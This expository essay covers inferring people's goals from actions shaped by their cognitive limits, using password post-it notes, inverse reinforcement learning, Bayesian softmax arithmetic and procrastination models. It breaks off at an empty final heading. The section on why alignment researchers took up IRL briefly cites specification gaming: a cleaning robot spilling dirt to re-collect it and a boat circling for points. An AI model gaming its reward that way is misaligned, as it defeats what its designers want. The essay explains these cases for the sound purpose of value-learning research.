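# Inferring a person's goals from actions that make sense only given their cognitive limits

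## Why would a sensible person write a password on a post-it note?

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Engineers want machines to do it too, because a system that assists people needs to know what they want, and nobody can list it all. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes two kinds of model. A forward model predicts actions from beliefs and goals, and an inverse model infers goals from actions. The learner is the system that does the inferring, and the person is the human it observes.

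Inferring a person's goals from their actions is harder when the person has cognitive limits, which are limits on what they can remember, know, attend to, compute or hold themselves to. Someone who works around a limit will do things that would be foolish for anybody without it. For example, a learner that assumes the person has a perfect memory has to explain the foolish-looking action some other way, and is likely to infer a goal the person doesn't have.

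Passwords make a good first example because almost everyone has some and security researchers have data on what people do with them. Suppose an office worker writes the password to a work account on a post-it note and sticks it to the monitor. The worker may not care about security. They may care but not have realized that visitors can read the note. Or they may care but be unable to remember a strong password, so the note is the best they can do. There is decent evidence that this last explanation is often right.

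### What else could the person have done?

The answer turns on the person's option set, meaning the actions they could in fact have taken, given their limits. Memorising a random password on the spot, at the moment the system demands one, is not in it for most people. What remains is roughly this:

- pick a strong password and keep it on paper;
- pick a weak one and keep it in the head;
- reuse a password they already know from another account;
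- pick a strong one, trust to memory, and put up with repeated lockouts and resets.

*Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and Datta, 2013) describes the dilemma as a choice between two places to keep a password. Memory is private, but people forget what they don't rehearse, so a person might use a sticky note (the paper's own example), which is reliable and convenient but can be read by others.

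A password on a post-it note is exposed mainly to people in the room. An attacker guessing passwords from another continent can't see the note, and the strong password written on it keeps that attacker out. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, makes a similar point in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He observes that a password on paper in a wallet adds risk only from someone who can get at the wallet, so the rule "don't write it down" has no benefit against an anonymous attacker. He does call leaving a note in plain view bad practice, which applies to a post-it on a monitor.

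On some systems, a short, memorable password is a better choice than a strong one written on a note, because the extra strength adds little security. Herley reports that a six-digit PIN can be enough where a site locks the account after a few wrong guesses. Strength matters a great deal only when an attacker can guess offline, which means they have stolen the site's file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses on their own machines.

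Often the person isn't allowed to choose a short, easy password. The current US federal guideline, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, covers people who log in to government systems. It requires at least 15 characters where the password is the login's only protection, and at least eight where there is a second factor. Systems must also refuse passwords on a blocklist of common or compromised ones. The guideline forbids the old demands for digits and special characters, so people can use a plain phrase, which is probably easier to remember than a jumble of symbols. But a learner that doesn't know short, easy words are ruled out will have trouble explaining why the person didn't just pick something they could remember.

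### How much does a strong password ask of memory?

In *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory*, Bonneau and Schechter largely debunked the long-held assumption among security people that users can't remember strong random secrets.

In February 2014, researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, for what looked like a study of attention. Participants had to log in 90 times within 15 days to play a one-minute game. After entering their own password, most of them also had to type a short code of four random letters or two random words, which the site displayed above the box. The site waited a third of a second longer at each login before showing the code, up to ten seconds, so typing from memory saved time. Once a participant had typed the code from memory three times in a row, the site added a second piece, and later a third.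 The full code was 12 letters or six words long, one of about 9.5 × 10^16 equally likely possibilities (56.4 bits).

Of the participants who finished, 94% eventually typed the whole code from memory, after a median of 36 logins. At least three days after the study ended, 98 of 112 (88%) could still recall it exactly. About two weeks after that, 61 of 104 (59%) could. Only 21% said they had stored the code outside their memory. The waiting and typing added a median of 6.9 seconds per login.

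These participants show that people can memorise a strong password, but they had advantages that the person at the monitor lacks. They had 36 spaced rehearsals, whereas an ordinary system shows a new password once, at enrolment. They also had only one code to learn and were promised $19 for finishing. Most had some suspicion that the code was the real subject of the study, which may have made them try harder. Even so, four in ten had forgotten it after a couple of weeks without practice. Remembering a strong password therefore seems possible, but it takes effort, sometimes a lot.

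A note can even be part of learning a password. Bonneau and Schechter describe an experiment from 2000 in which users with random passwords on real accounts asked for fewer resets than users who had chosen their own. The experimenters had encouraged the first group to write the password down until they had memorized it. On the first day, an observer can't tell such a note from one that will stay up for years.

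One code is also far less than the usual load. Herley puts the typical user at 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, each of which serves 3.9 sites. Blocki and colleagues worked out what it would take to do as the experts say and keep a separate strong password for every account. They assume that a memory survives if its owner rehearses it at least once in each of a series of lengthening windows: between day 1 and day 2, between day 2 and day 4, between day 4 and day 8, and so on. Logging in counts as a rehearsal. If logins to an account arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day, then the chance that a window of w days passes without one is

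e^(−λw),

and each empty window costs the person one deliberate rehearsal. Take the window from day 64 to day 128. For an account that the person visits daily the chance of missing it is e^(−64), which is nothing. For an account they visit once a year it is e^(−64/365), or about 0.84.

Adding this up over all windows and all passwords, Blocki and colleagues get 420 extra rehearsals in the first year for a very active user with 75 accounts, 35 of which are visited about once a year. If the same user takes one base password and adds a few letters from each site's name, the total is 0.023. These numbers are calculated from an assumption about memory, not observed. Under a harsher assumption, in which rehearsal never permanently strengthens a memory, the 420 becomes 23,396, so the exact totals deserve little trust. But the gap between the two strategies is very large under either assumption,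 and it explains why so many people reuse passwords despite being told not to.

### Do notes follow the burden?

If people write passwords down because they have trouble remembering them, they should do it more when the passwords get harder. Several studies that Bonneau and Schechter review found that stricter composition rules led more users to write their passwords down, and field studies in the late 1980s found the habit especially common with machine-generated passwords. Stricter rules make passwords harder to remember but presumably have little effect on how much people care about security, so indifference is a poor explanation for the extra notes.

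The "presumably" is needed because rules can also annoy people into not caring. *Validating an Agent-Based Model of Human Password Behavior* (Korbar, Blythe and colleagues, 2016) describes a hospital that installed proximity detectors with short timeouts to log out abandoned sessions. Irritated staff put Styrofoam cups over the detectors, which then permanently registered a person at the desk.

Korbar and colleagues built a simulation in which a software agent opens and uses accounts at 24 services and forgets passwords according to a standard psychological model of memory. The simulation tracks the agent's cognitive burden, roughly the amount of memory it devotes to passwords. Above 56 bits of burden, the agent starts to reuse old passwords, and above 68 bits it writes new ones down. Burden alone triggers these changes, as the simulation has no term for laziness or indifference.

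Over 30 runs, the agent reset its password 5.14 times on average, compared with the 4.51 implied by field data. It used each password for an average of 4.26 accounts, compared with an expected 3.85, and memorised a password after about 30 logins, close to the 36 reported by Bonneau and Schechter. The fit is respectable, but Korbar and colleagues adjusted the free parameters until the output agreed with the data. They checked resets, reuse and memorisation, but not how often real people write passwords down. The simulation therefore shows only that burden could be the cause of the post-it note.

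In a follow-up, *Modeling Aggregate Security with User Agents that Employ Password Memorization Techniques* (Novak, Blythe and colleagues, 2017), agents could start with a short password and lengthen it once they knew it well. In preliminary results, security across all the simulated accounts improved, even though the agents' goals were the same and only the effort of remembering had changed.

### Effort as a budget

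Herley argues that users not only struggle with security advice but are right to reject most of it. By his test, the total effort a rule requires from users should be less than the losses it prevents. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing it up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. A rule against this attack that takes every user two seconds a day does more harm than the attack.

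In *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User*, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot apply the same thinking to a whole collection of accounts. They argue that requiring a strong, unique password for every account gives users an impossible task as the collection grows, and that a realistic analysis has to count effort as well as losses. Writing later about company networks, they object to the slogan that passwords should be "as strong as possible" because it suggests that users have infinite effort to give. They add that companies with stringent rules appear to fare no better than companies without them.

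This isn't a full defence of the note, for two reasons. First, Herley shows that ignoring the advice is often in users' interest, but he assumes rather than shows that they ignore it for that reason. Someone who had weighed up the time involved and someone who couldn't be bothered would behave alike. Second, his figures concern consumers whose banks refund almost all losses. In an office, the harm from a break-in falls on the employer and colleagues, so a note that benefits the person who wrote it may be bad for everybody else in the building.

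Even so, experts have made the mistake he complains of. In *Passwords and the Evolution of Imperfect Authentication*, Bonneau, van Oorschot and colleagues (2016) blame simplistic models of users and attackers for leading security research to emphasize the wrong threats. The field was in the position of the learner, and its model of users didn't account for what they were able to do.

### When the note really is a mistake

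Sometimes writing a password on a post-it note is just a bad idea. If the likely intruder is a colleague, a visitor or a cleaner, the note gives the password to the wrong people. If a wallet or a locked drawer is within reach, sticking the note on the monitor instead saves only a second or two and exposes the password to the whole room. If the account locks after a few wrong guesses and the system accepts a memorable password, the person had little reason to write anything down.

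Limited memory also becomes a weaker reason for the note as the person keeps using the password. Someone who types the same password every working morning rehearses it 36 times in about seven weeks. Bonneau and Schechter's participants did their rehearsals much closer together, about nine a day, so the comparison is loose, but if a note still shows the daily login after a year, the reason is probably habit more than memory. A password for an account used once a year has a more lasting reason to be on paper, because its owner rarely rehearses it.

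Whether the note is sensible depends most on whether the person can use a password manager, a program that stores all their other passwords. With one, they need to remember only the strong password that opens it, though as Bonneau and Schechter point out, all the others then depend on that password. The note is hard to defend if the person has such a program and knows how to use it, but the program is not an option for someone whose employer forbids it or who has never heard of it.

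### What "the best they could do" means

The phrase needs a definition, because otherwise it can excuse anything (and critics say it can even with one). Let M be the set of mental procedures that the person is able to run: recall a string, think up a phrase, rehearse it for a month, copy it onto paper. Each procedure m leads to some action and so to some outcome, which has a utility U according to the person's own goal. Running m also has a cost C(m) in time and effort. The person is optimal relative to limits if they run the procedure

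m* = argmax over m in M of ( E[U | m] − C(m) ),

that is, the one with the highest expected utility minus the cost of thinking. A person without the limits could do better. Some limits act by removing procedures from M, as when nobody can recall twelve random letters after one glance. Others leave a procedure available and raise its cost, and the main lesson of Bonneau and Schechter's experiment is that learning a strong password belongs with these.

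The maximum runs over procedures rather than actions because finding the best action itself takes computation. In the classical theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, and the theory ignores the computation needed to find it. Ho and Griffiths remark that an agent following this theory literally could be paralysed by computing every outcome and its probability. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon objected that this ideal is unrealistic for any mind with finite resources, and he called his alternative bounded rationality. Researchers in artificial intelligence, including Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, later made the objection precise under the name bounded optimality. They asked which algorithm an agent with a given amount of computing power should run, since the algorithm determines how much thinking goes into each action.

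Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed in psychology, turns this standard into the hypothesis that people make roughly the best use of their limited mental resources, taking into account the time and effort that thinking requires. It can explain behaviour that looks like bias. For example, people who weigh up a gamble give extreme outcomes more attention than their probability warrants. Ho and Griffiths explain that this is a reasonable trade-off for someone who can consider only a handful of possible outcomes, because it makes the estimate vary less from one occasion to the next, although it also biases it consistently.

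One can also derive predictions from the hypothesis by treating each step of thought as an action that takes effort and computing when a sensible thinker would stop. In one experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, people chose between three snacks while a camera tracked their eyes. The model treats each moment of looking as a noisy sample of how much the person would like that snack. Taking more samples of a snack the person has already ruled out is wasteful, so an efficient chooser should look longer at the better ones, as people do.

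The definition distinguishes three explanations for the note. If it was a plain error, M contained a better procedure with no higher C, but the person failed to run it, like the worker who never thought of the drawer. If the person had a different goal, their U gives little weight to a break-in, and the note may be optimal. If the person did their best, their U gives a lot of weight to break-ins, but M or C left them no better option than paper.

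These people would react differently if each were given a working password manager and trained to use it. The person who couldn't remember the password would take the note down, while the one who doesn't care about security would leave it up. The person who overlooked that visitors can read the note would only have needed a colleague to mention it.

Korbar and colleagues report a case that comes close to such a test. A security officer made executives use the same password for their work and benefits accounts, and the executives stopped sharing it with their assistants. Their memories had not improved, but they now had something of their own to lose, so the earlier sharing probably reflected how little they cared about the work account.

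An observer can also mistake a deliberate choice for a cognitive limit. Six participants in Bonneau and Schechter's study finished all 90 logins without ever reaching the full code, and from the login records all six appeared to have failed to learn it. Bonneau and Schechter paid them a dollar each to explain. Two described trouble with memory, but the other four had learned the second piece and were hiding it so that the site wouldn't give them a third.

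## How does a learner infer a goal from an action, and how does it misread the note?

Those four participants would have fooled anyone who had only the login records, and a learner often has little more to go on. The standard machine learning technique for inferring goals is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how rewards produce behaviour.

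In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Chess suits this well because everyone agrees on the reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner watches someone act and looks for a reward that would explain the actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The learner misreads the post-it note mostly because it assumes the behavior it sees is optimal.

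The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe what an IRL learner starts with: a set of states S (the situations that can arise), a set of actions A, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For someone driving a car, the states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are signals to the steering wheel and brake, and T is the physics. The learner isn't given the reward function R, which represents what the driver is trying to bring about, and has to infer it from a record of states and actions: (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on.

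For the office worker, one state is "the system has just prompted for a new password" and one action is "write it on a note". T covers who might read the note and whether the worker will still know the password on Monday. In standard IRL, the learner takes S, A and T as given. It doesn't check whether the person could have done everything in A, so a mistake in A can only show up as a mistake in R.

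### Why alignment researchers took up IRL

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want. Trying to write that down as a reward tends to go badly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) give the example of a cleaning robot whose reward is the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can get more reward by spilling dirt and then cleaning it up. They also mention a real program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because circling collected more points than finishing the race. For many everyday tasks, it's hard to think of any reward at all. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat the complaint that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would get a robot to scramble an egg.

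IRL offers a way round this, since people who can't state their goals still act on them. Steinhardt and Evans credit Russell in particular with proposing it as a way for machines, including those much more powerful than any person, to learn human values. They think the idea is promising, partly because almost any record of human behaviour is potential data, but they argue that most of those records will be hard to use. For example, a video of two pilots isn't divided into states and actions, and the action that matters may be one pilot's nod to the other.

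The technique already works at scale on narrower problems. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They believe it is the largest published application of IRL. Route choice is probably an easier case, though, because most travellers can actually take most of the roads on the map.

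A machine could also copy what people do without inferring their goals, which is known as imitation learning. An assistant that copied the office worker would stick the password to the monitor, even if it could store any password forever and had no use for a post-it note. It needs to know the worker's goal so that it can pursue it with its own abilities. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that human behaviour is difficult to transfer directly to AI systems, because humans and AI systems face different tasks and have different actions open to them.

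### Running a model of behaviour backwards

Bayes' rule turns a model of how people act into a method for inferring goals. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with the observed actions to get a probability for each candidate reward function, where earlier methods had picked out a single one:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

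P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the goal was before the learner saw anything. Each of the other factors is a likelihood, or how probable that action would be if R were the person's goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the learner divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. A goal therefore gains probability whenever it makes the observed action more likely than its rivals do, even if the action is still unlikely under that goal.

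To fill in the likelihoods, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how goals turn into actions. If it assumed that people always take the best action, a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Researchers therefore usually adopt the softmax model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely and deviations are random:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)), where the sum runs over every action b in the option set.

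Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a under the goal being considered, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. Only differences in utility matter, so with β = 1, an action that is two units better than another is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. When an action has later consequences, U(a) has to include the value of everything that follows, so the learner must solve the person's planning problem again for each goal it considers. This takes a lot of computation, and most work on IRL approximates it.

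Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust explain that in economic models the person always picks the best option, but their choices look random because the observer can't see everything they care about. Bayesian IRL instead treats the randomness as the person's error. Either way, the learner needs the right set of options and the right utilities, and the person's cognitive limits affect both.

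Psychologists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning, and there is good evidence that people do something like it. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, described as an alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. While the path was still a shortest route to both A and B, they rated the two about equally. Once the alien had passed the obstacle and taken one step towards A, they clearly favoured A. An inverted softmax planner, with β = 2 and a one-in-four chance that the alien changed its goal after each step, predicted the average ratings very accurately.

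However, the maze involves no cognitive limits. The alien had nothing to remember, and Baker and colleagues assumed that it could see everything, so its beliefs were true. They acknowledge that a more general account would have to infer beliefs as well as goals.

### The behaviour equation

Critch and Krueger put the general problem in one line. Let p be the person's preferences, b their behaviour, and B the map from preferences to behaviour. Inferring the preferences means solving what they call the "behavior equation",

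B(p) = b,

for p. The learner can see b and wants to know p, and it can't get from one to the other without B. But B depends on a good deal besides preferences. Critch and Krueger list beliefs, planning, attention, memory, language production and motor functions.

In one example, the head of a law firm has long hoped to win a certain client. The client sends her a long email that ends by asking, without much hope, whether the firm would take it on as a client. She is having a busy week, misses the last line and replies "Thanks for the update." Anyone who assumed she had read every word would have to conclude she didn't want the client. Her assistant realises she may have overlooked the ending and tells her to read the email again.

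A learner with the wrong B will often still find a goal that fits the behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that even if IRL wrongly assumes people have unlimited attention, some sensible reward function may still capture their behaviour well enough. In the paper's comparison, the decision-maker must reach a goal without hitting cones or parked cars. The IRL learner is given this task, but can also credit the decision-maker with a bonus for visiting patches of ice. Ignoring memory limits can also lead a learner to infer a false goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that watches the key-presses of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords. Such a learner might infer that the person intends to keep resetting them.

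### The post-it note in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is exactly what a Bayesian learner would do.

Suppose the office worker has three options: memorise a strong password, write a strong one on a note, or memorise a weak one. The chances of a break-in are 1%, 3% and 10%, respectively. A break-in lowers utility by 100 for a person who cares about security and by 0 for one who doesn't. The learner initially considers these two goals equally likely and uses the softmax model with β = 1.

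Suppose one learner assumes that the person has a perfect memory. Another knows that the person would forget a memorised strong password half the time, and that the resulting lockouts and resets would make memorising it worth 20 less, whatever the person thinks about security. On average, forgetting therefore lowers the value of memorising a strong password by 10.

| What the learner supposes | U: memorise strong | U: write a note | U: memorise weak | Probability of the note |
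|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect memory, cares | −1 | −3 | −10 | 0.119 |
| Perfect memory, doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Limited memory, cares | −11 | −3 | −10 | 0.999 |
| Limited memory, doesn't care | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The top right figure, for instance, is e^(−3) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3) + e^(−10)) = 0.0498 / 0.4177 = 0.119.

When the first learner sees the note, it compares the top two rows. The prior odds are even, so its probability that the person cares falls from 50% to 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.333), or 26%. It falls because, in this learner's model, a caring person had a better option and passed it up. Someone who doesn't care has no reason to prefer any of the three options and picks each a third of the time, which makes them 2.8 times as likely to choose the note as someone who cares.

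The second learner compares the bottom two rows and gets 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.500), or 67%. Most of the difference comes from the caring person, whose chance of writing the note rises from 0.119 to 0.999. Memorising a strong password used to be their best option and is now their worst, and the note beats the next best option, the weak password, by seven units. The indifferent person changes less. They don't like being locked out either, so they give up on memorising a strong password and split evenly between the other two options. The second learner gets no higher than 67% because, in this example, half of the people who don't care also write notes.

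The second learner, which allows for the limit, can still infer that a person doesn't care. If the person had memorised a weak password, it would have given "cares" a probability of only 0.2%, because a caring person with the same poor memory would almost certainly have used a note. The sizes of all these effects depend on the invented costs and on β (a noisier person would make the first learner's mistake smaller).

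### Five notes are worse than one

More data pushes the first learner further from the right answer. Suppose the person writes notes for five different accounts, and both learners start with the same prior, see all five notes and treat them as independent choices. For the first learner, each note multiplies the odds on "cares" by 0.119 / 0.333, or 0.36. Five notes multiply them by about 0.006, which leaves "cares" at under 1%. For the second learner, each note roughly doubles the odds, so five bring them to about 32 to 1, or 97%.

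The five notes may not be independent evidence. Someone who writes down all their passwords may have made a single decision to do so, and a careful learner would therefore give the notes less weight. Both learners would then change their beliefs more slowly, but the first would still move toward the wrong conclusion.

Steinhardt and Evans found the same pattern when they ran IRL on a simple model of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. One learner modeled her as rational apart from softmax noise. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting this learner gave a very high probability that she didn't care about it. A second learner, which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, never gave that a high probability. When she did the task, the first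 learner's estimate jumped back to roughly where it had begun, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise.

### Misspecification

The first learner's error in the password example is called misspecification, which means that the true relation between goals and actions is not among those the learner considers. The person actually cares, has a limited memory and writes the note 99.9% of the time. The learner considers only a caring person who writes it 12% of the time and an indifferent one who writes it 33% of the time. Bayes' rule divides the probability between these two according to how well each predicted the notes, and it can't give any to a possibility the learner doesn't consider. With more data, the learner therefore becomes surer of whichever false account predicts the data better.

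A bad prior is a much smaller problem. If the second learner had started out suspicious, with only a 10% probability that the person cares, five notes would have raised that probability to 78%. If the first learner had started out trusting, at 90%, the same five notes would have lowered it to 5%.

Before seeing any notes, the second learner would have given five in a row a probability of 51%, but the first would have given it only about 0.2%. A learner that finds the data this unlikely under every goal it can think of should doubt its list of goals. The final probabilities don't reveal the problem, because dividing by the total makes them add up to 100% however small the total was.

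A learner can sometimes infer the wrong goal and still make very few prediction errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that infers the right goal but gets the details slightly wrong could easily predict less accurately, so a check on predictions alone might favour the false goal.

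### Inferring the limit as well as the goal

Researchers already know this. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several earlier papers to support the claim that identifying the reward depends on modelling the human correctly. In some of them, the learner explicitly learns how the person falls short of the best action. It adds that all of these papers assume the person's way of behaving stays fixed. That assumption fits passwords badly, because people get better at remembering a password as they use it.

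In practice a learner seldom knows how good a particular person's memory is, but it can treat this as another unknown. Give limited memory even odds, independently of whether the person cares. The learner now has four possibilities at 25% each, and they are the four rows of the table. After one note, it weights each row by the probability in the last column. These add up to 1.951, so the results are:

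- "cares": (0.119 + 0.999) / 1.951 = 57%
- "limited memory": (0.999 + 0.500) / 1.951 = 77%

The learner now gives limited memory a higher probability because it makes the note more likely whichever goal the person has. The 57% is an average of the two earlier answers, 26% and 67%, weighted by the probability the learner now gives each kind of memory. It is closer to 67%, the answer for limited memory, because after seeing the note the learner thinks the person's memory is probably limited. The same action is therefore evidence about both the person's memory and their goal, and the learner can't infer one without some belief about the other.

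After five notes, this learner puts "cares" at 97% and "limited memory" at over 99%. It does as well as the learner that knew about the person's memory from the start, because only the true one of its four possibilities makes five notes in a row at all likely. But it was lucky to have the right figures for how often people forget and how much forgetting harms them, and to have four possibilities that predicted different numbers of notes. If two of them had predicted the same number, their relative odds would have stayed the same however many notes the person wrote. Telling those two apart would require changing what the person can do, for instance by giving them a password manager.

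## What false goals does a learner infer when it overlooks other limits?

A learner that overlooks the memory limit behind the post-it note may wrongly infer that the person doesn't care about security. Overlooking other limits can lead it to infer other false goals. Steinhardt and Evans group the learner's possible mistakes by what it gets wrong about the person: the actions they can take, the information they have or their long-term plans.

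### Forgetting and not knowing

The forgetful computer user from the last section shows how a learner can mistake a memory limit for a goal. A standard planning model lets people be uncertain about the world but assumes that they remember whatever they have learned. In such a model, nobody forgets a password they chose last week, so nobody needs the reset page. When the person goes there anyway, the learner can attribute this to noise or infer that they find resetting passwords rewarding. By the tenth reset, noise is a poor explanation and the reward fits well. An assistant that inferred this goal might open the reset page at every login.

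It's also hard to fix the model by adding a little forgetfulness everywhere, because people forget some strings and not others. In *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues point out that people reliably forget a random string they made no effort to memorise, even when a lot depends on it. They also describe someone who walks around a big city for the first time and, a few days later, tries to find one of the restaurants they passed. The person will probably take an inefficient route, and a learner that assumed perfect memory might infer that they went that way because they like the scenery.

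Steinhardt and Evans illustrate missing knowledge with someone who travels from home to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knows everything relevant will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose getting to the cafe takes one unit of effort and a drink is worth five. Someone who just wants a walk gains one unit overall by going, and staying at home is worth zero to everybody. The learner uses the softmax model with β = 1 and starts with even odds between the two goals. If it assumes the person knew the cafe was closed, a thirsty person would get −1 from going and would go 27% of the time, while the walker would go 73% of the time. The learner therefore gives thirst a probability of only 27%. If it instead assumes the person thought the cafe was 90% likely to be open, going is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 to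 a thirsty person, who would go 97% of the time, and the probability of thirst rises to 57%.

A learner can also infer the wrong goal when it overlooks false beliefs or accidents. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may want to get better and falsely believe that the drug works. They may have picked up the wrong pill, in which case the action reveals almost nothing about what they think of this drug. Or they may want its side effects. If a learner assumes that the person knows the drug is ineffective and took the pill they meant to take, the only explanation left is that they want the side effects.

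A learner can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate what a person knows. The person's best plan may then look irrational, as when somebody walks past the nearest cafe because they know its coffee machine is broken.

### Why Alice looks as if she doesn't care

Alice, the procrastinator from the last section, knows when her task is due and hasn't forgotten it. Her limit is self-control. One learner modeled her as rational apart from softmax noise, and after she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Evans and colleagues publish the code for a version of this simulation, so readers can follow the inference step by step.

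Alice loses 1 by doing the work and then receives a reward R, which shrinks by 0.1 for each day she waits. The learner knows both amounts and has to infer R from eight equally likely values: 0.5 and the whole numbers from 2 to 8. The work is worth doing at every value except 0.5, so before day 1 the learner thinks there is a one in eight chance that Alice doesn't care enough to do it. The learner is also unsure how noisy her choices are, and considers values of β from 0.1 (nearly random) to 1,000 (nearly perfect).

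Suppose R is 4. Working on day 1 brings Alice 3 and working on day 2 brings her 2.9, so a rational Alice does the task at once. If R is 0.5, a rational Alice never does it. So if Alice waits on day 1, the learner can explain this by a low R, or by a high R and some noise.

An Alice who cares is likely to wait only if her choices are very noisy. At β = 100, if waiting loses her 0.1, the probability of a single wait is about 1 in 22,000. At β = 1, she waits a little less than half the time, but the probability of six waits in a row is still under 1%. An Alice who doesn't care and has little noise almost certainly waits all six days. After six days of waiting, the probability that she doesn't care rises from 12.5% to about 97%.

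With two days left, this learner gives Alice only a 0.5% chance of doing the work at the last minute. When she does it, the learner's estimate of R jumps back, because a low-noise Alice who didn't care would essentially never have done the work. Only very noisy versions of her remain plausible, and they act almost at random, so their actions reveal very little about R.

The other learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. The division shrinks tomorrow's effort a lot compared with today's, and shrinks a reward that is already a day away by less. Take R = 4 and k = 2, which are both among the values this learner considers. The reward arrives the day after the work, so on day 1 Alice compares:

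- working today: −1 + 4/3 = 0.33
- working tomorrow: −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45

She decides to work tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she makes the same comparison and puts it off again. On day 9 there is no tomorrow left. The reward has fallen to 3.2, and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, which is slightly better than missing the deadline, so she works. An Alice who cares about the task and has no noise at all therefore produces exactly the behaviour that the first learner could explain only by calling her erratic. (This Alice doesn't see the pattern coming. Someone who did could plan around it, as people do when they take a detour to avoid a temptation.)

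With two days left, the second learner gives only about a 20% chance that Alice will do the work at the last minute. Although this habit is common, the estimate is no higher because the learner also gives weight to two other possibilities: that Alice is rational and doesn't care, or that she discounts so steeply that she won't start even on the last day.

### Blaming the wrong limit

Alice is a simulation, and the second learner did well because it was given correct information about her weakness. Real people put things off for other reasons. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) argue that some delay may be a good decision about when to work.

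*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take and misses the deadline. The student's limit is a false belief about time, so hyperbolic discounting would be the wrong explanation. The 2019 paper warns that choosing a particular model of how people fall short is a big assumption, and that a learner can do arbitrarily badly if it is wrong. A learner that had misjudged Alice and now attributed every delay to weak self-control might misjudge how much the student cared about the work. It would also offer the wrong help, since the student probably needs a realistic estimate more than a push to get started.

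Self-control problems in general can lead a learner to give harmful help. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models decision-makers as having two systems, roughly one quick and automatic and one slow and deliberate. It shows that ordinary IRL, which assumes a single rational actor, can infer the wrong goals for them and suggest interventions that leave them worse off. An adapted algorithm inferred the goals correctly and made helpful interventions possible, but like the second learner, it was built to assume the right kind of decision-maker.

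### Not looking far enough ahead

People also have a limited ability to plan, because the number of possible futures grows very quickly with each step. A common shortcut is to plan only a few steps ahead and then plan again. Evans and colleagues show that a learner that overlooks this shortcut can overestimate how much someone likes a familiar option.

In their example, a person repeatedly chooses between two options. One always yields chocolate. The other yields either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the person, who hasn't tried it, thinks there is a 30% chance that it's champagne. Champagne is worth 20 to them. The learner knows all this, sees the person take the chocolate, and has to infer what chocolate is worth to them.

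Let that value be c, and let N be the number of choices. A perfect planner sees that trying the unknown option once could pay off many times over. They would try it, and go back to chocolate if it yielded nothing, unless

N × c ≥ 0.3 × 20 × N + 0.7 × (N − 1) × c.

The left side is what the person gets by always taking chocolate, and the right side is what they can expect from experimenting first. Solving for c gives c ≥ 6N / (0.3N + 0.7). A learner that assumes perfect planning must conclude that chocolate is worth at least 9.2 with two choices to make, and at least 16.2 with ten. But someone who looks only one choice ahead compares c with 0.3 × 20 = 6 and takes the chocolate whenever it's worth more than that. With ten choices, the learner could infer that they like chocolate more than twice as much as they do.

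Many everyday choices are ambiguous in this way. Someone who orders the same dish every time they visit a restaurant may love it, or may never have thought about how many more times they'll eat there.

### Options the person never had

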